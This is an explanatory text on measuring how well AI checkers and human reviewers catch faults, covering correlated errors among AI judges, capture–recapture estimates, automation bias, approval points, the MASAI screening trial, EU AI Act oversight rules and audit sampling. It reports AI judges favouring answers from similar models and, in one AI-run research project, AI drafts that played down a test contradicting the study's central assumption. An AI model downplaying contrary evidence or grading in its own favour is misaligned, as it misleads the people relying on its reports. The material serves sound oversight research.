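In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the overlap for AI judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

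effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each judge's error rates but made the errors independent, the panel reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of such a gap, apart from one unstable method that improved accuracy on one set of items and reduced it on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

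Unanimous agreement was also less reliable than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. With independent judges, about 99.98% of unanimous answers would have been right. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, though they did not always give the same wrong answer.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

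The effective number of votes can understate how many faults get past every checker. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.21, so the three checkers have 2.1 effective votes. If they behaved like 2.1 independent checkers, about 33 faults would get past all of them, but 54 do.

### The rate at which every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this overlap by counting the questions that every model in a group gets wrong. If these make up a share β of all questions, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1−β of them. A similar limit applies to checkers. When all of them accept a faulty output, their verdicts are the same as for a correct output they all accept, so no rule based on the verdicts alone can flag one without flagging the other.

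Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17. That puts β, the share of problems that every model fails, at 5.2%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A perfect method for choosing among the 67 answers would therefore reach 94.8% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

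For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen asked 79 of these questions again without the answer options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, some model in a large group is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Similarly, with enough checkers that can only accept or flag an output, at least one will flag almost any fault by chance, but they will also flag many correct outputs by chance.

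Correlations between pairs of models cannot determine β. For two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the correlation ρ does settle the matter, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. The share of faults that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂)).

With miss rates of 20% and the correlation of 0.21 from the blind-spot example, two checkers both miss about 7.4% of faults, or 74 of 1,000. The formula does not extend to three checkers, because the same miss rates and correlations are compatible with different numbers of faults getting past all three. That number is 74 if every pair misses the same 74 faults, and zero if each pair misses a different 74, since the third checker then always catches them. In the blind-spot example it is 54. Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any group of three or more checkers.

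In practice, estimates based on pairs of models were too low. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but the measured rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high. This factor is uncertain (between 1.7 and 3.4 at 90% confidence) because there were only 17 joint failures. The underestimate was larger for larger groups of models. Chen explains this with the formula from the blind-spot example, in which no model can solve certain problems and the models fail independently on the rest.

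A team can avoid the problem by testing the whole group as if it were one checker. If 5 of 100 known faults get past all three checkers, the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is about 10%. To show that the joint rate is no higher than the 0.8% expected if the checkers missed faults independently, the group would have to catch every one of about 373 known faults. For life-critical software, the number of known faults needed would be impossible to reach. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates such software requires.

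### Whether stronger models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would agree a third of the time. On another set, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

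*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, using a different measure, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The measure compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Both studies found that this similarity affects AI judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model. The Llama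 model was nevertheless more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Stronger models can share fewer misses even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. Out of 1,000 faults, both miss 72. If better models halve each miss rate to 10% but the correlation rises to 0.5, both miss 55. However, the second checker now catches only 45% of the faults that the first one misses, down from 64%. A team that assumed independence would expect 10 joint misses from the new pair, so its estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5, up from 1.8 with the old pair.

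### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The overlap between the faults two checkers find can also be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. Software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

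Suppose one checker finds 60 faults in a large program and another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second checker has found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all faults, then its 50 are two-thirds of 75. The two checkers have found 70 different faults between them (60 + 50 − 40), so an estimated 5 remain. In general,

estimated total = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each checker finds and m is the number that both find. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive this formula and recommend a version that corrects for small samples, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1. Here it gives 74.9.

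The estimate assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find a fault the first one found than a fault the first one missed. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Two checkers from the blind-spot example would each find 800 of the 1,000 faults, with about 674 in common. The formula would give a total of 950, omitting the 50 faults in the blind spot, which neither checker finds.

Faults that are hard but not impossible to find cause the same error. Suppose there are 50 easy faults, of which each of two checkers finds 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each checker then finds 50 faults, and about 41 of these are common to both. Together they find about 59. The estimated total is 61, so only 2 faults seem to remain when the real number is 41.

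*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found the same bias in tests on real inspections, where the methods tended to underestimate the number of defects, most of all with fewer than four inspectors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of medical studies, explains that the estimate is instead too high when a case in one source is less likely to appear in the other. This could happen if a team gave its two checkers different kinds of fault to look for.

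False alarms also push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that when biologists identify animals from genetic samples, a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that never turns up again. A false alarm that only one checker raises has the same effect. If 10 of the first checker's 60 reports were false, the correct estimate would be 50 × 50 / 40, or 62.5 instead of 75.

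Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. With three logs that lost actions independently, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number. When Theodoro made two of the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third could not show, only 19% did. The intervals were barely wider, so their width gave little sign that the estimates were bad. A third log can reveal some of the dependence between the other two, but the method still needs an assumption, which the data cannot test, about how all three overlap.

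Capture–recapture may still help a team decide whether to check again. In simulations of two-person inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that the corrected formula led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting a document twice. If the checkers report only real faults and tend to find the same ones, a high estimate is a good reason to check again, but a low estimate is weak evidence that few faults remain.

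### What makes checkers fail differently

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, running the same model again added nothing, while other systems found errors that it had missed. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also found that different models run in the same reviewing tool flagged partly different paragraphs.

Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. On difficult multiple-choice questions, a vote among the different models was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, the vote was usually worse than the best model's own answers, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

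Choosing models from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how much their errors overlap. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims and read the verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models belonged to the same family.

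Reading the models with probes instead of using their written answers did not make their errors less correlated either. Two probes together accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The rate of such cases is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. It is not an upper bound, because the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

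Evidence from a separate source can help much more. In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the two components that forwarded an AI system's logs, so both logs lost records at the same time. With those two logs alone, the confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 that had technical problems. The interval contained the true number in 269 runs when Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which did not pass through either component. Running code also gives a checker evidence that reading it does not. For Lean proofs, an independently written kernel caught bugs that the official one had missed.

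Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware engineers, who look for what makes duplicate parts fail together and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. A team with AI checkers can do the same by collecting faults that all the checkers missed and asking what evidence would have revealed them. Suppose the 50 faults in the blind spot show up only when the code runs. Adding a fourth checker that reads the code like the other three would reduce the number of faults that get through from 54 to 51. Replacing one of the three with a checker that runs the code would reduce it to about 15, assuming the new checker also misses 20% of faults and errs independently of the other two.

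## What human reviewers add

A team can measure the detection rate and false alarm rate of a person who reviews AI output, just as it can for any other checker. What the person adds to an AI checker depends on which of three jobs the team assigns.

Human reviewers first judge the outputs that the AI has flagged. In the running example, the AI checker flags 1,250 of 10,000 outputs, and 800 of those are faulty. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of these faults and clears 90% of the 450 false alarms. The reviewer then releases 405 correct outputs but also 80 faulty ones. The reviewer never sees the 200 faulty outputs that the AI accepted, so 280 of the 9,235 released outputs are faulty, and the residual error rate rises from 2.3% to 3.0%. Reviewing flagged outputs recovers correct ones, but it cannot reduce the number of faulty outputs released.

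The second job is to review everything while seeing the AI's advice. The reviewer can now catch faults that the AI accepted, but the advice may influence what the reviewer notices.

The third job is to supply the standard of correctness by labelling outputs as faulty or correct. The AI's advice can affect this job too. Suppose the labellers can see the AI's verdicts and so recognise only 120 of the 200 faults the AI accepted. The AI's miss rate then appears to be 120 / 920, or 13%, when it is really 20%.

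### Experts and planted AI errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people catch an AI judge's mistakes. The judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

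If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They flagged 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

If a person with the overall rates reviewed the 8,750 outputs that the AI accepts in the running example, they would catch 88 of the 200 faults and hold back 855 correct outputs. The residual error rate would fall from 2.3% to 1.4%, but fewer than one in ten of the flagged outputs would be faulty. If the 200 faults were as hard to spot as the two-point errors, the rate would fall only to 1.8%.

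Experts who recognised an error in the AI's score often left their own score unchanged. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping a score is often the right response to bad advice, since the experts had already judged the video themselves. But a team that collects only final scores would not learn that the experts distrusted the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement as a signal for further review.

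The experiment also shows how AI advice can affect the reference scores used to judge accuracy. One researcher set these scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. Seeing the AI's real scores brought the experts 0.14 points closer to these reference scores on average. When the reference came from the experts' unaided scores alone, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of the gain may be due to practice, because no group scored the videos twice without AI.

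Using only the experts' scores can also miss errors, because experts can all overlook the same mistake. The narration of one biology video put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. The bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

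Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures cover only ratings made with AI suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without them.

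Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other group advice with planted errors. The group given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

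Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care physicians would correct AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

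Evidence attached to the advice can make matters worse if it only seems to support the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

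In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined the grouping. Still, the citations were least useful for exposing plausible wrong answers, which is where the physicians needed them most.

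Not every trial finds much harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases that pathologists reviewed with its help. Only 12 cases met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The trials differ in many ways, but how hard the AI's output is to check may partly explain why their results differ. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

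Automation bias also undermines the usual calculation for two checkers. Suppose the AI accepted 200 faults, and a reviewer working alone would miss 20% of them, or 40. If the AI's verdict leads the reviewer to approve half of the outputs unread, the reviewer misses all 100 faults in that half and 20 of the 100 in the other. The total is 120, three times as many, although the reviewer's skill has not changed.

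### Why people miss rare faults

People also miss more when there is little to find. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare times it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

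A good AI checker creates these conditions. In the running example, it reduces the share of faulty outputs from 10% to 2.3% before the reviewer sees them. If it caught 95% of faults instead of 80%, the reviewer would see one faulty output in every 172. People also trust an accurate checker more, and *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* discusses Mosier and Skitka's finding that people who trust a system more are less likely to notice its failures. A reviewer will therefore probably catch a smaller share of faults in real work than in a test where half the outputs are faulty.

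### Approval points in AI-run research

In some systems, people approve or stop the work at fixed points instead of reviewing every output. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on social science research by AI agents. They ran 280 projects on four datasets. In the main experiment of 200 projects, half ran without human intervention, while in the other half a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper. Three experts then looked for critical defects without being told which arrangement had produced each project.

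The failure rate was 72% without human approval and 16% with it. But the second arrangement also replaced AI-written code for data processing and estimation with fixed programs, so people cannot take all the credit. A smaller experiment with 80 projects separated the two changes:

| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | 70% failed | 45% failed |
| Fixed programs | 35% failed | 20% failed |

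Approval points reduced failures in both rows, but with 20 projects in each cell, either difference could be due to chance.

If the human reviewer refused to approve a project because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted it as successful containment, not as a failure. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but a reviewer who stopped every project would have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35% of the projects with approval points lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because the reviewer had stopped many of the others.

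The failure rate is also lower than the residual error rate because its denominator includes stopped projects. If the person had stopped 36 of 100 projects and 16 others had failed, the failure rate would be 16%, but the residual error rate would be 25% of the 64 that went ahead. The experts' blinding was probably imperfect too, since only one arrangement could end a project with a refusal.

An approval point works only if the person uses it to check something. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for literature reviews in which people must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 users (35%) reported high trust in its summaries "without additional human checking". This is a reported attitude, not observed behaviour, and some users may have taken the phrase to mean checks beyond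 the required ones. But a single click satisfies each approval point, so the system's records look the same whether a user reviewed the material carefully or not at all.

### Breast screening as a test of the whole process

Faults that both an AI system and a person miss are usually hard to count. Breast cancer screening is an exception, because many missed cancers cause symptoms later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a normal screening and the next one an *interval cancer*.

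The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two processes. In the standard process, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

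| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the process with AI was at most 20% worse, and it did. It did not show that the process misses fewer cancers, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". The comparison is based on only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

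The detection rate rose significantly, mostly because screening found more cancers and not because fewer appeared later. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or 12%. The miss rate therefore fell by a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, mainly because of the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these may have been growing so slowly that they would not have appeared before the next screening.

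Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses because some start to grow only after the screening, but they show where a process that combines AI and radiologists can miss cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the AI system used in MASAI gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read each of the other 55%.

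The clearest gain was a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload. The trial had no AI-only group, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

### The case for human review

People are most useful when they have evidence that the AI lacks. A doctor who checks an automatic transcript of a consultation was there and remembers what the patient said. Omissions remain hard to catch, but *For the record*, a review of such transcription systems, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

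People also know what they wanted, so the person who asked for a program may see at once that it solves the wrong problem.

Finally, a person can take responsibility for stopping the work. In one project Zhu and colleagues describe, AI agents studied the effect of a Chinese health insurance scheme. A statistical test contradicted the study's central assumption, but the AI's early drafts played this down. The person at the last approval point refused to let the paper go ahead.

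### The case against relying on it

Adding a person doesn't always improve on the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a newer trial by Everett and colleagues found a larger benefit for physicians, but still no clear advantage for physicians working with the AI over the AI alone. These trials used written cases, so the physicians couldn't examine a patient, which would have been their main source of extra evidence.

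Human review also cannot keep up as the number of outputs grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the number of outputs by the time each review takes and compares the result with the reviewers' available hours. If the workload grows by 30% a year and the hours stay fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point of overload by only 2.6 years. The model is simple and its growth rates are assumed, but Naito also cites evidence that hurried review is worse. When promotions left patent examiners with less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

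An overloaded reviewer may still take the blame for errors that get past review. The researcher Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Measures that help

The most common advice is to have reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI from influencing their first verdict, but not their final one. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered every question alone first, and they still changed right answers to wrong ones. AI advice can also help when reviewers don't judge first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

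The more certain benefit is that the team can use the first verdict to measure what the reviewer would have caught alone, and how often the AI's advice corrected the answer or made it wrong. A team can also hold back any output that the reviewer flagged at first, even if the reviewer changed their mind after seeing the AI's verdict, but this causes more false alarms.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found experimentally that making people do some work before they accept advice reduces over-reliance. Islam and colleagues note that people like such measures less than quicker designs. For literature reviews, they propose that users open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the points where an error would do the most harm, but they have not tested this.

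Explanations from the AI are a weaker remedy. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use and product type. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the experiments with trained physicians suggest that awareness is not enough. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors.

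When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The law does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

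## A worked example of layered checking with human audits

A team can combine these methods by having an AI checker read everything, people review what it flags, and other people audit a sample of what it accepts. The example below puts the 10,000 outputs through all three stages. All the rates are assumptions, and a real team would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Assumed rate | Value |
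|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% |
| AI checker's detection rate | 80% |
| AI checker's false alarm rate | 5% |
| Share of flagged faults that reviewers recognise | 80% |
| Share of the AI's false alarms that reviewers clear | 100% |
| Share of unflagged faults that auditors recognise | 70% |
| Auditors' false alarm rate | 0% |

The catch rates assumed for people may be too high. The experts who checked an AI judge's scores of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors.

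### Reviewing the flagged outputs

The AI flags 1,250 outputs, of which 800 are faulty. Reviewers remove 640 of the faulty outputs, wrongly clear the other 160, and correctly clear the 450 false alarms. Adding the cleared outputs to the 8,750 that the AI accepted gives 9,360 accepted outputs. Of these, 360 are faulty: 200 that the AI missed and 160 that the reviewers wrongly cleared. The residual error rate is 3.8%, compared with 2.3% for the outputs accepted by the AI checker alone.

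The rate rises because 160 of the 610 outputs that reviewers clear, or 26%, are faulty. The team also recovers 450 good outputs, about three for each fault it lets back in. To keep the rate at 2.3%, reviewers could clear only about 10 faults along with the 450 good outputs, so they would have to recognise nearly 99% of the flagged faults.

### Auditing what the AI accepted

Next, auditors examine a random fifth of the 8,750 unflagged outputs. These 1,750 outputs contain about 40 of the 200 hidden faults, and the auditors find 28. Removing these 28 faults leaves 332 among 9,332 outputs, so the residual error rate falls only from 3.8% to 3.6%. The auditors read about 62 outputs for each fault they find, while the reviewers of flagged outputs read about two.

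The audit removes few faults, but it lets the team estimate how many remain. The auditors found faults in 1.6% of their sample. Dividing by their detection rate of 70% gives 2.3%, or 200 of the 8,750. This estimate depends on the detection rate being right. If the auditors really catch only 44% of faults, they will find about 18, and the team, still assuming 70%, will estimate about 130 hidden faults instead of 200.

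Auditors should also work without seeing the checker's verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) drew 300 numbers at random from those that AI agents had added or changed in draft papers, and two AI models audited them blind. The models agreed that 13 were wrong and disagreed about another 9, so the error rate is about 4%, or about 7% if all the disputed numbers are wrong. In an earlier audit, the auditors could read the recipes attached to the numbers. They reported 40 errors, and auditors working blind later disagreed with 17 of them.

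### A bound for everything released

For 28 faults in a sample of 1,750, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the fault rate is 2.2%. Dividing by the auditors' 70% detection rate raises it to 3.1%, or at most 273 of the 8,750 unflagged outputs. If the 70% comes from a test in which the auditors found 70 of 100 planted faults, their true detection rate could be as low as 62%. Using 62% instead raises the bound to 3.6%, or 311 outputs, and lowers the combined confidence to 90%.

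This bound does not cover the 610 outputs that reviewers cleared, so those need a separate sample. Suppose auditors recheck 200 of them, again recognise 70% of faults, and so find about 37 faults. That gives a bound of 34%, or 206 of the 610. If we take the 70% as known, adding the two bounds gives at most 479 faults among all 9,360 accepted outputs, with 90% confidence. Once the team removes the 65 faults that the auditors found, at most 414 remain among 9,295 outputs, or 4.5%, compared with a true rate of 3.2% in this example.

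Published audits often contain too few errors for a tight bound. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, used a model to exclude irrelevant papers and audited 207 of the exclusions. One was a mistake, an error rate of 0.48% (95% interval 0.01% to 2.66%). That rate suggests about nine wrongly excluded papers among the 1,860 unaudited exclusions, but there could be anywhere from none to 50. The review estimated that about four of the nine would have qualified for inclusion, enough in the worst case to reverse one finding that rested on a narrow majority (42 of 83).

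### Choosing which outputs to audit

A random audit spends most of its time on correct work. If the checker also gives each output a suspicion score, auditors can concentrate on the accepted outputs with the highest scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the faults that remain among the outputs nobody reviews:

error rate among unreviewed outputs = π(1−R)/(1−b),

where π is the error rate before the review, b is the share of outputs reviewed and R is the share of faults in the reviewed part. A random fifth contains about a fifth of the faults, so R equals b and the unreviewed outputs are no better than before. If the riskiest fifth contains 60% of the faults, the error rate among the rest falls from 2.3% to 1.1%.

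But an audit of only the riskiest outputs provides no evidence about the others. Estimating the total number of faults requires every output to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Each fault found then counts as one divided by that chance, so a fault from a group with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten.

Suppose the riskiest 1,750 of the 8,750 unflagged outputs contain 120 of the 200 hidden faults, and the other 7,000 contain 80. The team audits 60% of the riskier group and 10% of the rest, which again comes to 1,750 outputs. On average, the auditors find 50.4 faults in the riskier group and 5.6 in the rest. Dividing each count by its group's audit rate gives 50.4/0.6 + 5.6/0.1, or 140, and dividing that by the detection rate of 70% gives 200. If the team ignored the difference in audit rates, it would estimate 400.

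| How the team chooses 1,750 outputs | Faults found | Estimate of hidden faults | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28 | 200 | 35 |
| 40% of the riskier group, 15% of the rest | 42 | 200 | 31 |
| 60% of the riskier group, 10% of the rest | 56 | 200 | 35 |
| All of the riskier group, none of the rest | 84 | None for the rest | – |

Moderately favoring risky outputs in the audits uncovers more faults and makes the estimate more precise. Favoring them more strongly uncovers still more, but the estimate then depends on a few faults with large weights.

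Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses this method every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that using risk scores to choose the sample raised its share of violations by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but extreme use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. Less accurate simulated scores widened the interval but left the estimate correct on average, because the scores affect only which items get a label.

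A model's stated confidence can serve as the risk score even if it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions into confidence bands and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. Labelling the same number of answers in every band gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because most answers fell into a few bands. Labelling each band in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 points from the best possible allocation.

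Different confidence bands can also call for different decisions. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), another literature review, audited papers that its AI model had rejected. None of 90 high-confidence rejections was a mistake, which put an upper bound of about 4% on the share of mistakes in that group, and its authors accepted those rejections. They marked 9 of 60 medium-confidence rejections for further review.

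If the team doesn't know in advance where the faults are, it can learn from a pilot audit. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, first audit a random pilot sample, then draw a second sample in which each item's chance of selection depends on how uncertain the outcome is in its group. Their estimator works like prediction-powered inference, with weights that correct for the unequal chances of selection.

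### Food-assistance payments

A simulation of US food-assistance payments examines a similar process with realistic errors. The programme, SNAP, helps low-income households buy food. Its payment error rate is the amount that states overpay or underpay as a share of all benefits. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

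*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares three ways for staff to find errors before the state pays. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest. In the second, an AI system reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the AI's flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags.

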